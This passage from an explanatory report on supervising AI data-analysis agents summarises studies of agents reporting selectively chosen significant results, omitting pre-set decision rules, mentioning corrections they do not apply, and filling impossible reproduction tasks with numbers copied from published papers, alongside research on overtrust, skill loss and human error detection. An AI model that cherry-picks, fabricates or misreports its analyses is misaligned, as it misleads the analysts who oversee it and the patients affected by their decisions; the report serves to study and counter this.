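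Claude Code mostly reached its new verdicts by leaving out a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, which would have constrained them. When the request was neutral, 11 of its 20 plans included such a rule, for example that at least four of six outcomes had to show a significant negative effect. When Claude Code was told to find support, only eight plans did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. Another run set a rule after seeing its results, and declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction.

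A reviewer can catch this fault in a single analysis by comparing the conclusion with the full table of estimates, but not if she receives only the conclusion and the estimate that best supports it.

### Published numbers in place of missing results

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and code of 54 papers and set them 221 tasks that involved reproducing particular results. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to say so. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Both models are older than those in the immigration study. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

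| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Also the published paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Also an instruction to match the paper | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When told to match the paper, both agents sometimes invented results for the impossible tasks, filling the gaps with numbers from the paper. The instruction may not be the cause in Claude Code's case, since its accuracy on these tasks had already fallen to 63.3% when it had the paper but not the instruction. Codex's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% after the instruction was added. Each percentage is based on only 30 attempts, from three runs of ten tasks.

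The same instruction made Codex more persistent. It failed to produce an answer in 17.8% of tasks when it had only data and code, but in 0.5% when it also had the paper and the instruction. Someone who looked only at its overall accuracy would conclude that the instruction had helped.

Fabrication is easier to detect than specification search. An analyst can catch a fabricated number by rerunning the agent's code and seeing that it does not produce the reported result. Rerunning the code will not show that the agent selected a result from a hundred specifications, because the selected result will reproduce.

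### Why the studies reached different results

The reproduction study gave agents a published number to match. Some tasks lacked the data needed to calculate it, so agents could match it only by copying it. The two immigration studies had complete data, so an agent could satisfy a request by choosing among real estimates or interpreting them generously.

A stated belief moved the estimates in one immigration study but not in the other, and this difference is harder to explain. One reason may be that the researchers measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single result that each agent chose to report. The other team averaged all the estimates in a run, about 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex under the neutral request, so an agent could not change the average by choosing one favourable estimate. This explains only part of the difference, because Miao and colleagues also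 saw the averages drift apart from round to round. Their prompt told agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, which may have strengthened the effect.

The models also differed. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested this explanation by repeating the belief experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the immigration data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original model, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its belief.

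Gunsilius and colleagues also question one of the original numbers. Miao and colleagues report a gap of 5.7 between the two groups' average z-statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error), but the gap in their chart is 4.2. The repeat on Sonnet 4.6 gave a gap of 4.5.

Newer models still select results when the request encourages them to. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. A single test chosen beforehand would be significant about 5% of the time. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 data sets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. A hospital manager might well write a similar request without intending to bias the analysis.

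### Replaying an agent to measure selection

Gunsilius and colleagues use the fact that a researcher can reset an agent and run it again, which is impossible with a human analyst. If the agent chooses an analysis mainly when its result looks good, it should choose that analysis more often on data where the result is favourable. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the agent once on the full data, and keep its request, its chosen analysis, its code and its p-value.
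2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data, without using any person or other sampling unit twice in the same sample.
3. Run the original code on each sample. Put the sample in the favourable group if the p-value is at least as small as the original one, and in the unfavourable group otherwise.
4. Give samples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent with the original request. After each copy has committed to its own analysis, ask whether it matches the original in its statistical model and in the hypothesis it tests.
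5. Compare how often the agent chose the original analysis in the two groups, and use the two rates to correct the p-value.

If p is the original p-value, a₁ the rate of matches in the favourable group and a₀ the rate in the unfavourable group, then

corrected p = p·a₁ / [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀]

The p-value rises if the agent chooses the analysis more often when its result looks favourable, and stays the same if the agent chooses it equally often either way.

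In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues posed as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank and asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most compelling finding" in the immigration data. The agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.0123. While working, it had described trying the other outcomes as "a breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays suggested that the result did influence its choice, since it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) but only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%).

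The corrected p-value is the share of the agent's reports of this analysis that would have a p-value of 0.0123 or less if immigration had no effect. In 10,000 data sets with no effect, about 123 would give a p-value that small. The agent would report this analysis in 15.8% of those, or about 19, and in 6.4% of the other 9,877, or about 632. So about 19 of the 651 reports would have a p-value that small, which makes the corrected p-value about 0.03. The finding remained significant after allowing for the limited number of replays.

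In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test specified beforehand detected the effect in 79% of data sets, but the corrected test found a significant result in only 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

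Another application shows why review alone could not replace this procedure. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a well-known minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. An AI reviewer judged 98.5% of GPT-6-Luna's analyses methodologically sound, but in the replays the agent was 1.7 times as likely to choose its original analysis when the result was at least as favourable as it had been the first time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no measurable selection on the same task, and declined to lead with the most compelling result because it had looked at about 30 results.

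### What replay assumes and costs

The correction relies on several assumptions:

- The request does not depend on the data, and no human changes it after seeing results.
- The original test would have been valid if someone had chosen it beforehand.
- The agent's code is correct, and the agent accurately describes and compares its analyses.
- The agent chooses the analysis often enough for researchers to estimate the two rates, and its selection on small samples resembles its selection on the full data.
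- The sampling units are independent. The hospital would have to sample patients and keep all of a patient's stays together.

These assumptions exclude many ordinary analyses. If the analyst reads an early result and asks the agent to adjust for one more variable, she makes part of the selection herself, and the replays cannot reproduce it. The method also does not cover time series. An open-ended request can lead to so many different analyses that the original rarely recurs. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials without effects, no replay matched the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate.

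The main cost is rerunning the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues used 240 or 640 replays per analysis in their simulations, 1,000 for the immigration finding and 3,000 for the minimum wage finding. Miao and colleagues reported that each run cost $1.68 and took 15 minutes for a different agent and task. At those rates, 640 replays would cost about $1,075 and take 160 hours of agent time, although many could run at once. That may be reasonable for a finding that will change how a hospital treats patients, but not for a routine chart.

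Asking the agent to correct for its own search takes less computation than replay but is unreliable. A common correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. In the minimum-wage task, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas replay gave 0.053. On smaller samples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The number of tests an agent runs depends on what it sees in the data, and a valid correction would also have to cover the analyses it would have reported if the data had looked different. In the simulated trials, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents often mentioned a correction in the report but never used the corrected p-value for the headline finding.

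### Overseeing every analysis that someone tried

Errors of selection are therefore not visible in the single analysis under review, so the practitioner has to oversee the whole set of analyses as well as the one in the report. For the home nursing study, the analyst needs all twenty runs, the request behind each, and the rule her colleagues used to choose one. She can then see whether the reported effect is typical of the twenty or much larger than the rest.

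Agents make this easier in one respect, because software can save every specification they try, while human analysts rarely record the models they abandon. But a trace covers only one session. If her colleagues started a new session for each run, the trace they send could be complete and still omit the other nineteen runs. The hospital would need to keep the traces centrally, or at least compare the number of runs in the report with the agent's usage records.

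The analyst can also select for a result through her own reviews. Suppose she asks for another look at every estimate that shows no benefit from home nursing, but approves the first one that shows a benefit. Each request may be reasonable, but together they amount to a specification search. Committing to the main specification before anyone sees a result would prevent this. If it is too late for that, she can apply the same checks to favourable and unfavourable results, and report every version she sent back and why.

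## Overtrust, and when not checking is reasonable

An analyst who has the code, the features and all twenty runs of the home nursing study may still decide not to look at them. That can be a mistake or a sensible use of her time, and a manager who knows only that she skipped the check can't tell which.

### What counts as overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its reliability and the stakes justify. People who overtrust a system have misjudged it or the stakes, usually by believing that errors are rarer or less harmful than they are. An analyst who doesn't check an agent's chart for the staff newsletter is not overtrusting the agent, because an error there would do almost no harm.

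Suppose she approves the faulty feature that gave a patient with 5 medicines a count of 60. Overtrust is one possible reason, but several other things could be going on:

- Automation bias: she noticed that 60 was high but accepted it because the agent had computed it.
- Complacency: she never opened the table, because the agent's earlier tables had been fine.
- Fatigue: it was her fortieth table that day, and she read it without taking it in.
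- Lack of skill: she studied the code carefully but did not know that a join can multiply rows.
- Knowing use of a tool she distrusts: she suspected an error, but the report was due in an hour.

Automation bias and complacency often accompany overtrust. Fatigue, lack of skill and time pressure can affect even an analyst who knows exactly how often the agent is wrong, so telling her its error rate would not help. A tired analyst needs a break, an unskilled one needs training or a colleague's help, and one with an impossible deadline needs more time.

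Most of these ideas come from research on factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do by itself, the less practice and awareness its operators have, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed later experiments and explained both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for the operator's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

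Attention is limited, and someone who looks away from a reliable system to deal with an unreliable one may be using their attention well. Calling this complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple standard compares what a check saves with what it costs. Let p be the probability that a result contains an important error, d the detection rate, L the loss if nobody finds the error, and c the cost of the check. The check pays when

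p × d × L > c

Suppose a result has a 2% chance of being wrong (p = 0.02), a check has a 40% chance of finding the error (d = 0.4), a missed error loses $50,000 (L), and the check costs $200 (c). The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.4 × $50,000 = $400, twice the cost, so the analyst should check. Over 1,000 such results, she would find 8 of 20 errors on average, preventing $400,000 of losses for $200,000 of work. Checking would cost more than it saves if p fell below 1% or L fell below $25,000, with the other values unchanged.

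The rule leaves out false alarms. If she wrongly objects to 10% of sound results and each false alarm causes $1,000 of needless work, that adds 0.98 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $98 to the cost of a check, and the check is still worth doing. At $2,500 per false alarm, the total cost would be $445 and the check would lose money.

The loss is often the hardest number to estimate, and it may fall on someone other than the person checking. If the readmission model misses a sick patient, the patient is harmed, but the analyst is the one who has to spend the afternoon checking. An analyst who considers only the effects on herself will check too little, even if she estimates p perfectly.

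### After 200 correct results

An analyst reads an agent's work on 200 results, finds nothing wrong, and stops reading. If all 200 really were correct, her best estimate of p is very low, but at 95% confidence the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. That is above the 1% at which the check in the example breaks even, and she would need about 300 correct results in a row to rule out a rate of 1%. Stopping at 200 is a close call, and a careful person could defend it.

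Her actual evidence is weaker, because she knows only that she found no errors and may have missed silent ones. Suppose the agent is wrong 20% of the time and she catches only 2% of its errors by reading. About 40 of the 200 results would be wrong, and on average she would catch fewer than one. The chance that she catches none is (1 − 0.20 × 0.02)²⁰⁰, or about 45%.

The record does help her decide whether to keep reading in the same way, because her rate of catches is an estimate of p × d, the product used in the rule. With these figures, each reading saves 0.20 × 0.02 × 50,000 = $200, exactly what it costs, so she loses little by stopping. But she would be wrong to conclude that the agent is reliable. A slower check against patients' original records would cost $2,000, expose half the errors, and save $5,000 per result. She would see no reason to consider it if she thought p was close to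 zero.

To learn about p, she needs separate evidence about d. Planted errors could supply it, as in the British exercise with a sabotaged model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting them in an agent's output. If she caught 20 of 50 planted errors, her record of 200 results with no errors caught would suggest that p is below about 4%. If she caught only one of the 50, the same record would be compatible with an error rate of 74%. The quality of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and the subtlest real errors are hard to imitate because nobody has noticed them yet.

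An agent's good record can also go out of date. Its developer may replace the underlying model, or the analyst may go from asking it for routine charts to asking it for a model that decides which patients get a phone call. Once she has stopped reading the agent's work altogether, she will have no evidence of how well it performs after either change.

### How data scientists and programmers judge machine output

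Data scientists misjudged their tools before AI agents existed. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to study how they used two interpretability tools, which chart how each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The tools were meant to help people find problems in a model, but some users took the charts as a sign that the model was sound.

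In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people checked data-driven articles with an AI tool that frequently drew broken or wrongly scaled charts. They often disregarded the charts but still trusted the tool's written conclusions. A broken chart is a reason to look more closely at a conclusion drawn from the same data, though it does not prove the conclusion wrong. Participants with professional experience of data or AI used the tool as little as they could, to keep control of the analysis.

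In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) measured how well programmers judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition is false. Developers hope that people can review a few AI-written assertions instead of a whole program, but this works only if people can tell when an assertion is wrong. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its output. Half of the assertions were wrong.

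The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. For a function that returned the items two lists had in common, 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion accepted it. The wrong assertion failed when an item appeared twice in one list, and only 10% of those who saw it noticed. In the review formula given earlier, the overall rates give d = 0.49 and f = 0.26. A reviewer with those rates would reduce the share of wrong analyses from 30% to about 23%.

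The programmers who wrongly accepted a bad assertion took 97 seconds on average, while those who correctly rejected one took 123 seconds. Programming experience did not predict accuracy. Average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the programmers were right or wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that confidence stayed flat while detection of silent defects varied.

Explanatory comments did not help overall either. Some left out part of what the assertion required, and programmers who saw these were less accurate than those who saw exact comments and more confident than those who saw no comments. An agent's summary of its own analysis could have the same effect if it describes most steps correctly but leaves one out.

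It is less clear that overtrust caused the errors. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be inclined to accept AI suggestions, but also that it may be harder to show that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison with assertions that people believed a human had written. When ten other programmers thought aloud during the task, they relied partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. The assertions came from old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though how hard a logical condition is to read does not depend on which model wrote it.

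### The effort of checking

Checking tires the analyst. She then takes longer to check each result, so c rises, and misses more errors, so d falls. At some point checking is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent has not become more reliable.

Fan, Liu and colleagues measured this burden in an experiment with 60 participants and three Python tasks, according to CHI 2026 map's review of their conference paper, *When Help Hurts*. Participants worked without AI or with one of three kinds of assistant, all running on the same model. The researchers combined signs of checking and repair, including failed runs, pauses, rewritten code and switches between windows, into an index of "verification load". AI help reduced workload, saved time and made correct code more common. But stress and fatigue rose over the tasks, and verification load explained part of the rise.

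*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload, regardless of code size or programmer experience. The tasks probably explain why this differs from Fan and colleagues' result. Participants in the 2026 study had to understand existing code, so they still had to read it, and they also had to compare the assistant's explanation with it. Fan and colleagues' participants had to write code, and the assistant could do some of that for them. Reviewing an agent's finished analysis is closer to understanding existing code.

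Both studies concern sessions with one assistant. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that researchers have found exhaustion among people who supervise many AI tools at once. Exhaustion is different from overtrust, because an exhausted analyst may distrust every line and still approve it.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go beyond fatigue and argue that agents gradually erode the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, overseeing an agent takes sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill in the task to recognise a mistake. But agents produce more material than anyone can read closely, and most of it needs no correction, so the overseer becomes a passive observer. She then gets less practice at looking for evidence and solving problems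 herself, so her skills decline and she relies more on the agent, which reduces her practice further.

Training may also reinforce overtrust. Developers often use people's approval to judge and improve AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries over ones that expose doubtful choices, which gives the next overseer even less reason to stop and think. This happens whenever approval differs from the judgement a careful check would produce, even if no developer intends it.

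Mitchell and colleagues dispute that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person is supposed to authorise as it works. They also doubt that better explanations and logs would be enough, because people have to read these with the same limited attention.

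Their reply shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but not that skills decline over time. The paper makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people may lose concentration during an hour of approvals, which older research on automation supports well. The second is that they may lose abilities over months or years. For this claim, the paper reports no experiment of its own and relies on a mix of surveys, personal accounts and small studies.

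### Experiments on skill loss

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence, though mostly about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

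The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which most resemble finding a fault in an agent's code. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned.

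Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so stronger developers may have asked better questions.

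Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the second, people solved fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had every answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and people who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. (The first experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group.) Most AI users (61%) said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had scored similarly on a test beforehand, but here too people chose how to use the assistant.

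A 10-to-15-minute session cannot erode a skill someone has had for years. The participants may have been less willing to make an effort after getting easy answers, particularly since there was no penalty for skipping a problem. The developers learning Trio had no skill in it to lose. Evidence about experienced people is more limited. Scientific American describes a study of endoscopists in Poland as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, but Liu and colleagues describe earlier research on such losses as largely correlational or limited to small samples.

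The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than Mitchell and colleagues make. People who get answers from AI learn less from the task and do worse immediately afterwards. A junior analyst who has always had an agent write her joins may never learn to recognise a faulty one. It is not yet known whether a statistician with twenty years' experience would forget how to.

### What delegation makes time for

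Defenders of delegation reply that some skills are no longer worth keeping, and that handing over routine work frees attention for harder questions. The hospital's analyst does not need to remember the syntax of a join. If the agent saves her a day of coding, she can improve the analysis by using that day to ask the laboratory about the 999s and the nurses about patients who live alone. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering syntax will matter less than designing a system. Anthropic also suggests that AI may speed up work for people who already have the skills but hinder people still learning them.

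This reply is strongest for experienced practitioners, who can judge work they no longer do themselves, and weaker for people who use AI to do work they never learned. Shen and Tamkin cite research on non-technical consultants who could do data science tasks with AI but could no longer do them once they lost access to it. Such a consultant can deliver an analysis that she has no way to check.

The reply also depends on people using the time they save for harder questions. Neither experiment measured this, and a manager might just as easily ask for twice as many analyses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI to maintain their skills. The hospital's analyst could build a few features by hand each month and compare them with the agent's. This would take time, but it would give her some independent evidence about p.

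### Making people think before they accept an answer

A more immediate remedy is cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they have to think before accepting an answer. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic pauses in this way. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 participants. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

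Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or decide first and then revise their answer if they wanted to. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
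| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing, people answered correctly more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than they would have done with no AI. Forcing barely changed accuracy over all questions, so people probably also rejected more good advice. It could still be worthwhile where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

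Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. The benefit of forcing was also larger on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so an organisation that relies on such prompts may help its most careful reviewers most.

An agent often presents a plan with many steps, rather than a single answer such as a meal suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions about such plans with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing. One group answered a question about the plan's assumptions, another answered a question about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both, and a fourth had no questions. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental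 load. Asking both questions did not add to the benefit and may have reduced it.

The result may not carry over from writing to data analysis, but the prompt suits the hospital's case. The hospital could require the analyst to write down what the agent assumes about a blank sodium reading before she approves the plan for the readmission model. She would have to find out in order to answer, whereas she could click "approve" without knowing that the question existed. The hospital should not choose prompts by how helpful people think they are, because participants in the writing study thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, even though the one about assumptions worked better.

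## How often people catch the errors

The hospital's analyst may miss a mistake even if she stops to think and then reads the agent's work. Researchers have measured how often people miss errors by giving them material that contains errors and counting how many they find. Much of this research is older than AI agents, and it gives a rough idea of how many errors a careful person catches without AI.

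### Errors planted in manuscripts

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, and sent all three to every reviewer over the course of the study. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

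Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. This fault affects the trial's main comparison. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

Some reviewers received face-to-face training or a self-taught package between papers, but this had little effect on how many errors they caught. Cochrane's 2023 evidence review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, reports that trained reviewers caught an average of 3.25 errors out of nine, compared with 2.7 for untrained reviewers. These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers, and Cochrane rates their certainty as low.

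The review formula given earlier uses the share of wrong analyses that a reviewer rejects, which can differ greatly from the share of errors she finds. Suppose she has a 29% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, and can reject an analysis if she finds at least one. If the analysis contains only one error, she has a 29% chance of finding it. If it contains nine, she has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.71⁹) of finding at least one, but she still misses about six on average. An agent that corrected only the errors she named would leave the rest in the analysis.

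Reviewers may do no better with errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real clinical trials in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, which are mostly omissions.

### Spreadsheet inspection

A peer reviewer often has only the paper to go on, while an analyst can open the agent's code and data. Spreadsheets offer a closer comparison, because an inspector can see every formula and one wrong formula can still produce a plausible total. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reviewed the research. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. If each of n cells in a chain of calculations has a chance e of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

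1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of e = 0.039 per cell, the chance of at least one error is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. Similarly, auditors and researchers who spent days inspecting each of 85 spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 94% of them.

People are much worse at finding such errors than at avoiding them. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors, but some errors were much harder to find than others. In one experiment, experienced developers searched a spreadsheet for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of the developers found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found the simplest, and nobody found all 14.

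Panko writes that omissions are especially hard to find, particularly when the person who built the spreadsheet misunderstood the situation. In one experiment he describes, experienced users inspected a spreadsheet faster than others but found no more errors. He argues that people tend to overestimate how well they check their work because they remember the errors they fixed and don't know how many remain.

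### What extra inspectors add

A single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of code, by Panko's account, so software companies have long inspected code in teams. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes one study in which individuals found 23% of the errors in a program and teams of three found 44%. In a spreadsheet experiment, students working alone found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%.

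The students gained by pooling their lists rather than by discussing the spreadsheet. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) describes another experiment, in which everyone worked alone. The researchers then combined the results for every possible group of three people. On average, the three had together corrected 81% of the errors.

These gains are smaller than they would be if people missed errors independently. Three independent inspectors who each find 63% of errors would together find 95% (1 − 0.37³), instead of 83%. For the program, the figure would be 54% instead of 44%. This is probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find. If only one inspector in ten notices a particular error, three inspectors together have a 27% chance of finding it.

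### A trial with and without ChatGPT

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people check an analysis. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. It ran at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two further checks on the findings.

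The organisers chose articles in which they had already found mistakes by the original researchers, such as faulty merges, but had not yet made them public. They did not plant any errors themselves. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

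| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims, for instance by changing the outcome variable. After adjustment for differences such as team size and seniority, the gap was about one major error per team, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance. Teams also reported an average of 0.68 errors that were not real, with no clear difference between the three groups.

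The human-only teams' advantage is less certain than the table suggests. It was concentrated among teams that used Stata, a statistics program, rather than R. It also nearly disappears on another measure, the share of known errors each team missed. AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, but the 95% interval runs from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. The two measures may differ because teams also found errors that the organisers had not known about.

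The average team missed 85% of the known errors, and the researchers' estimates imply that even human-only teams missed roughly 78%. The participants had the data, the code and most of a working day, and were explicitly told to look for errors. But they had not seen the article before that morning, and they became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did.

The trial does not establish why teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that participants may have shifted some responsibility to the AI, or that skilled programmers tried harder without it. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams said they had given ChatGPT small jobs such as finding files and writing standard code. People who do those jobs themselves look through the original code, so delegating the jobs may also have reduced the chances of noticing a mistake.

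The AI-led teams were involved all day, since nothing happened unless they asked for it. But they saw only ChatGPT's responses, and they found about one major error for every four teams. A manager who reads only an agent's summaries is in a similar position. The trial can't separate the effect of seeing only the responses from the effect of the AI's weakness, because both applied to the same teams.

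The AI was weak by current standards. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through ChatGPT, which could run Python but not the Stata and R code that came with the articles. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was of little use because it could not process files.

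Newer agents are better at reproducing results. In the benchmark by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex both reproduced a large share of published findings, with Claude Code well ahead. But the benchmark tested agents alone, and an agent can reproduce a published result perfectly by running code that contains an error. The benchmark therefore does not show whether people would find more errors with a current agent than without one.

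### People and AI compared with either alone

Before the trial, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had combined the results of many experiments. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

This is a demanding comparison. If a person finds 30% of errors, an AI system finds 50%, and the two together find 45%, the AI has helped the person, but the organisation would have caught more errors by using the AI alone. In the trial, however, people alone did best at finding major errors, followed by AI-assisted teams and then AI-led teams.

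The experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's agents, so its average is now mainly of historical interest. But Brodeur and colleagues' explanation for such losses may still apply. People can rely on an AI system when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and making the system more accurate does not by itself help them tell when it is wrong.

### Business professionals who expected mistakes

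The participants in the trial were researchers who could read code, but many people who ask AI for an analysis cannot. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) studied marketing and sales workers who used data in their jobs but had no professional experience of programming or data science. In the first of two surveys, ten of them reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented TV company. An older language model, Llama 3.1, had written and run the code. The participants saw only a plain-language description of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

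Virk and Liu did a lot to make the participants careful. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its flaws. Each received $8 for taking part, and the three who did best received another $6.

Even so, the participants did not reliably catch any of the flaws, and each of them missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, it had to choose the levels of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but it considered only levels within the company's past range. Nobody objected, although spending more than before is an obvious option. Most participants also missed that the AI had not considered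 holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales.

They did worst at noticing what the AI had left out. One task was to add features that would help predict sales, and the AI did not include the delayed effect of earlier marketing. None of the ten participants named any missing feature. This agrees with Panko's observation about omissions in spreadsheets. The readmission model's lack of a feature for help at home is the same kind of omission.

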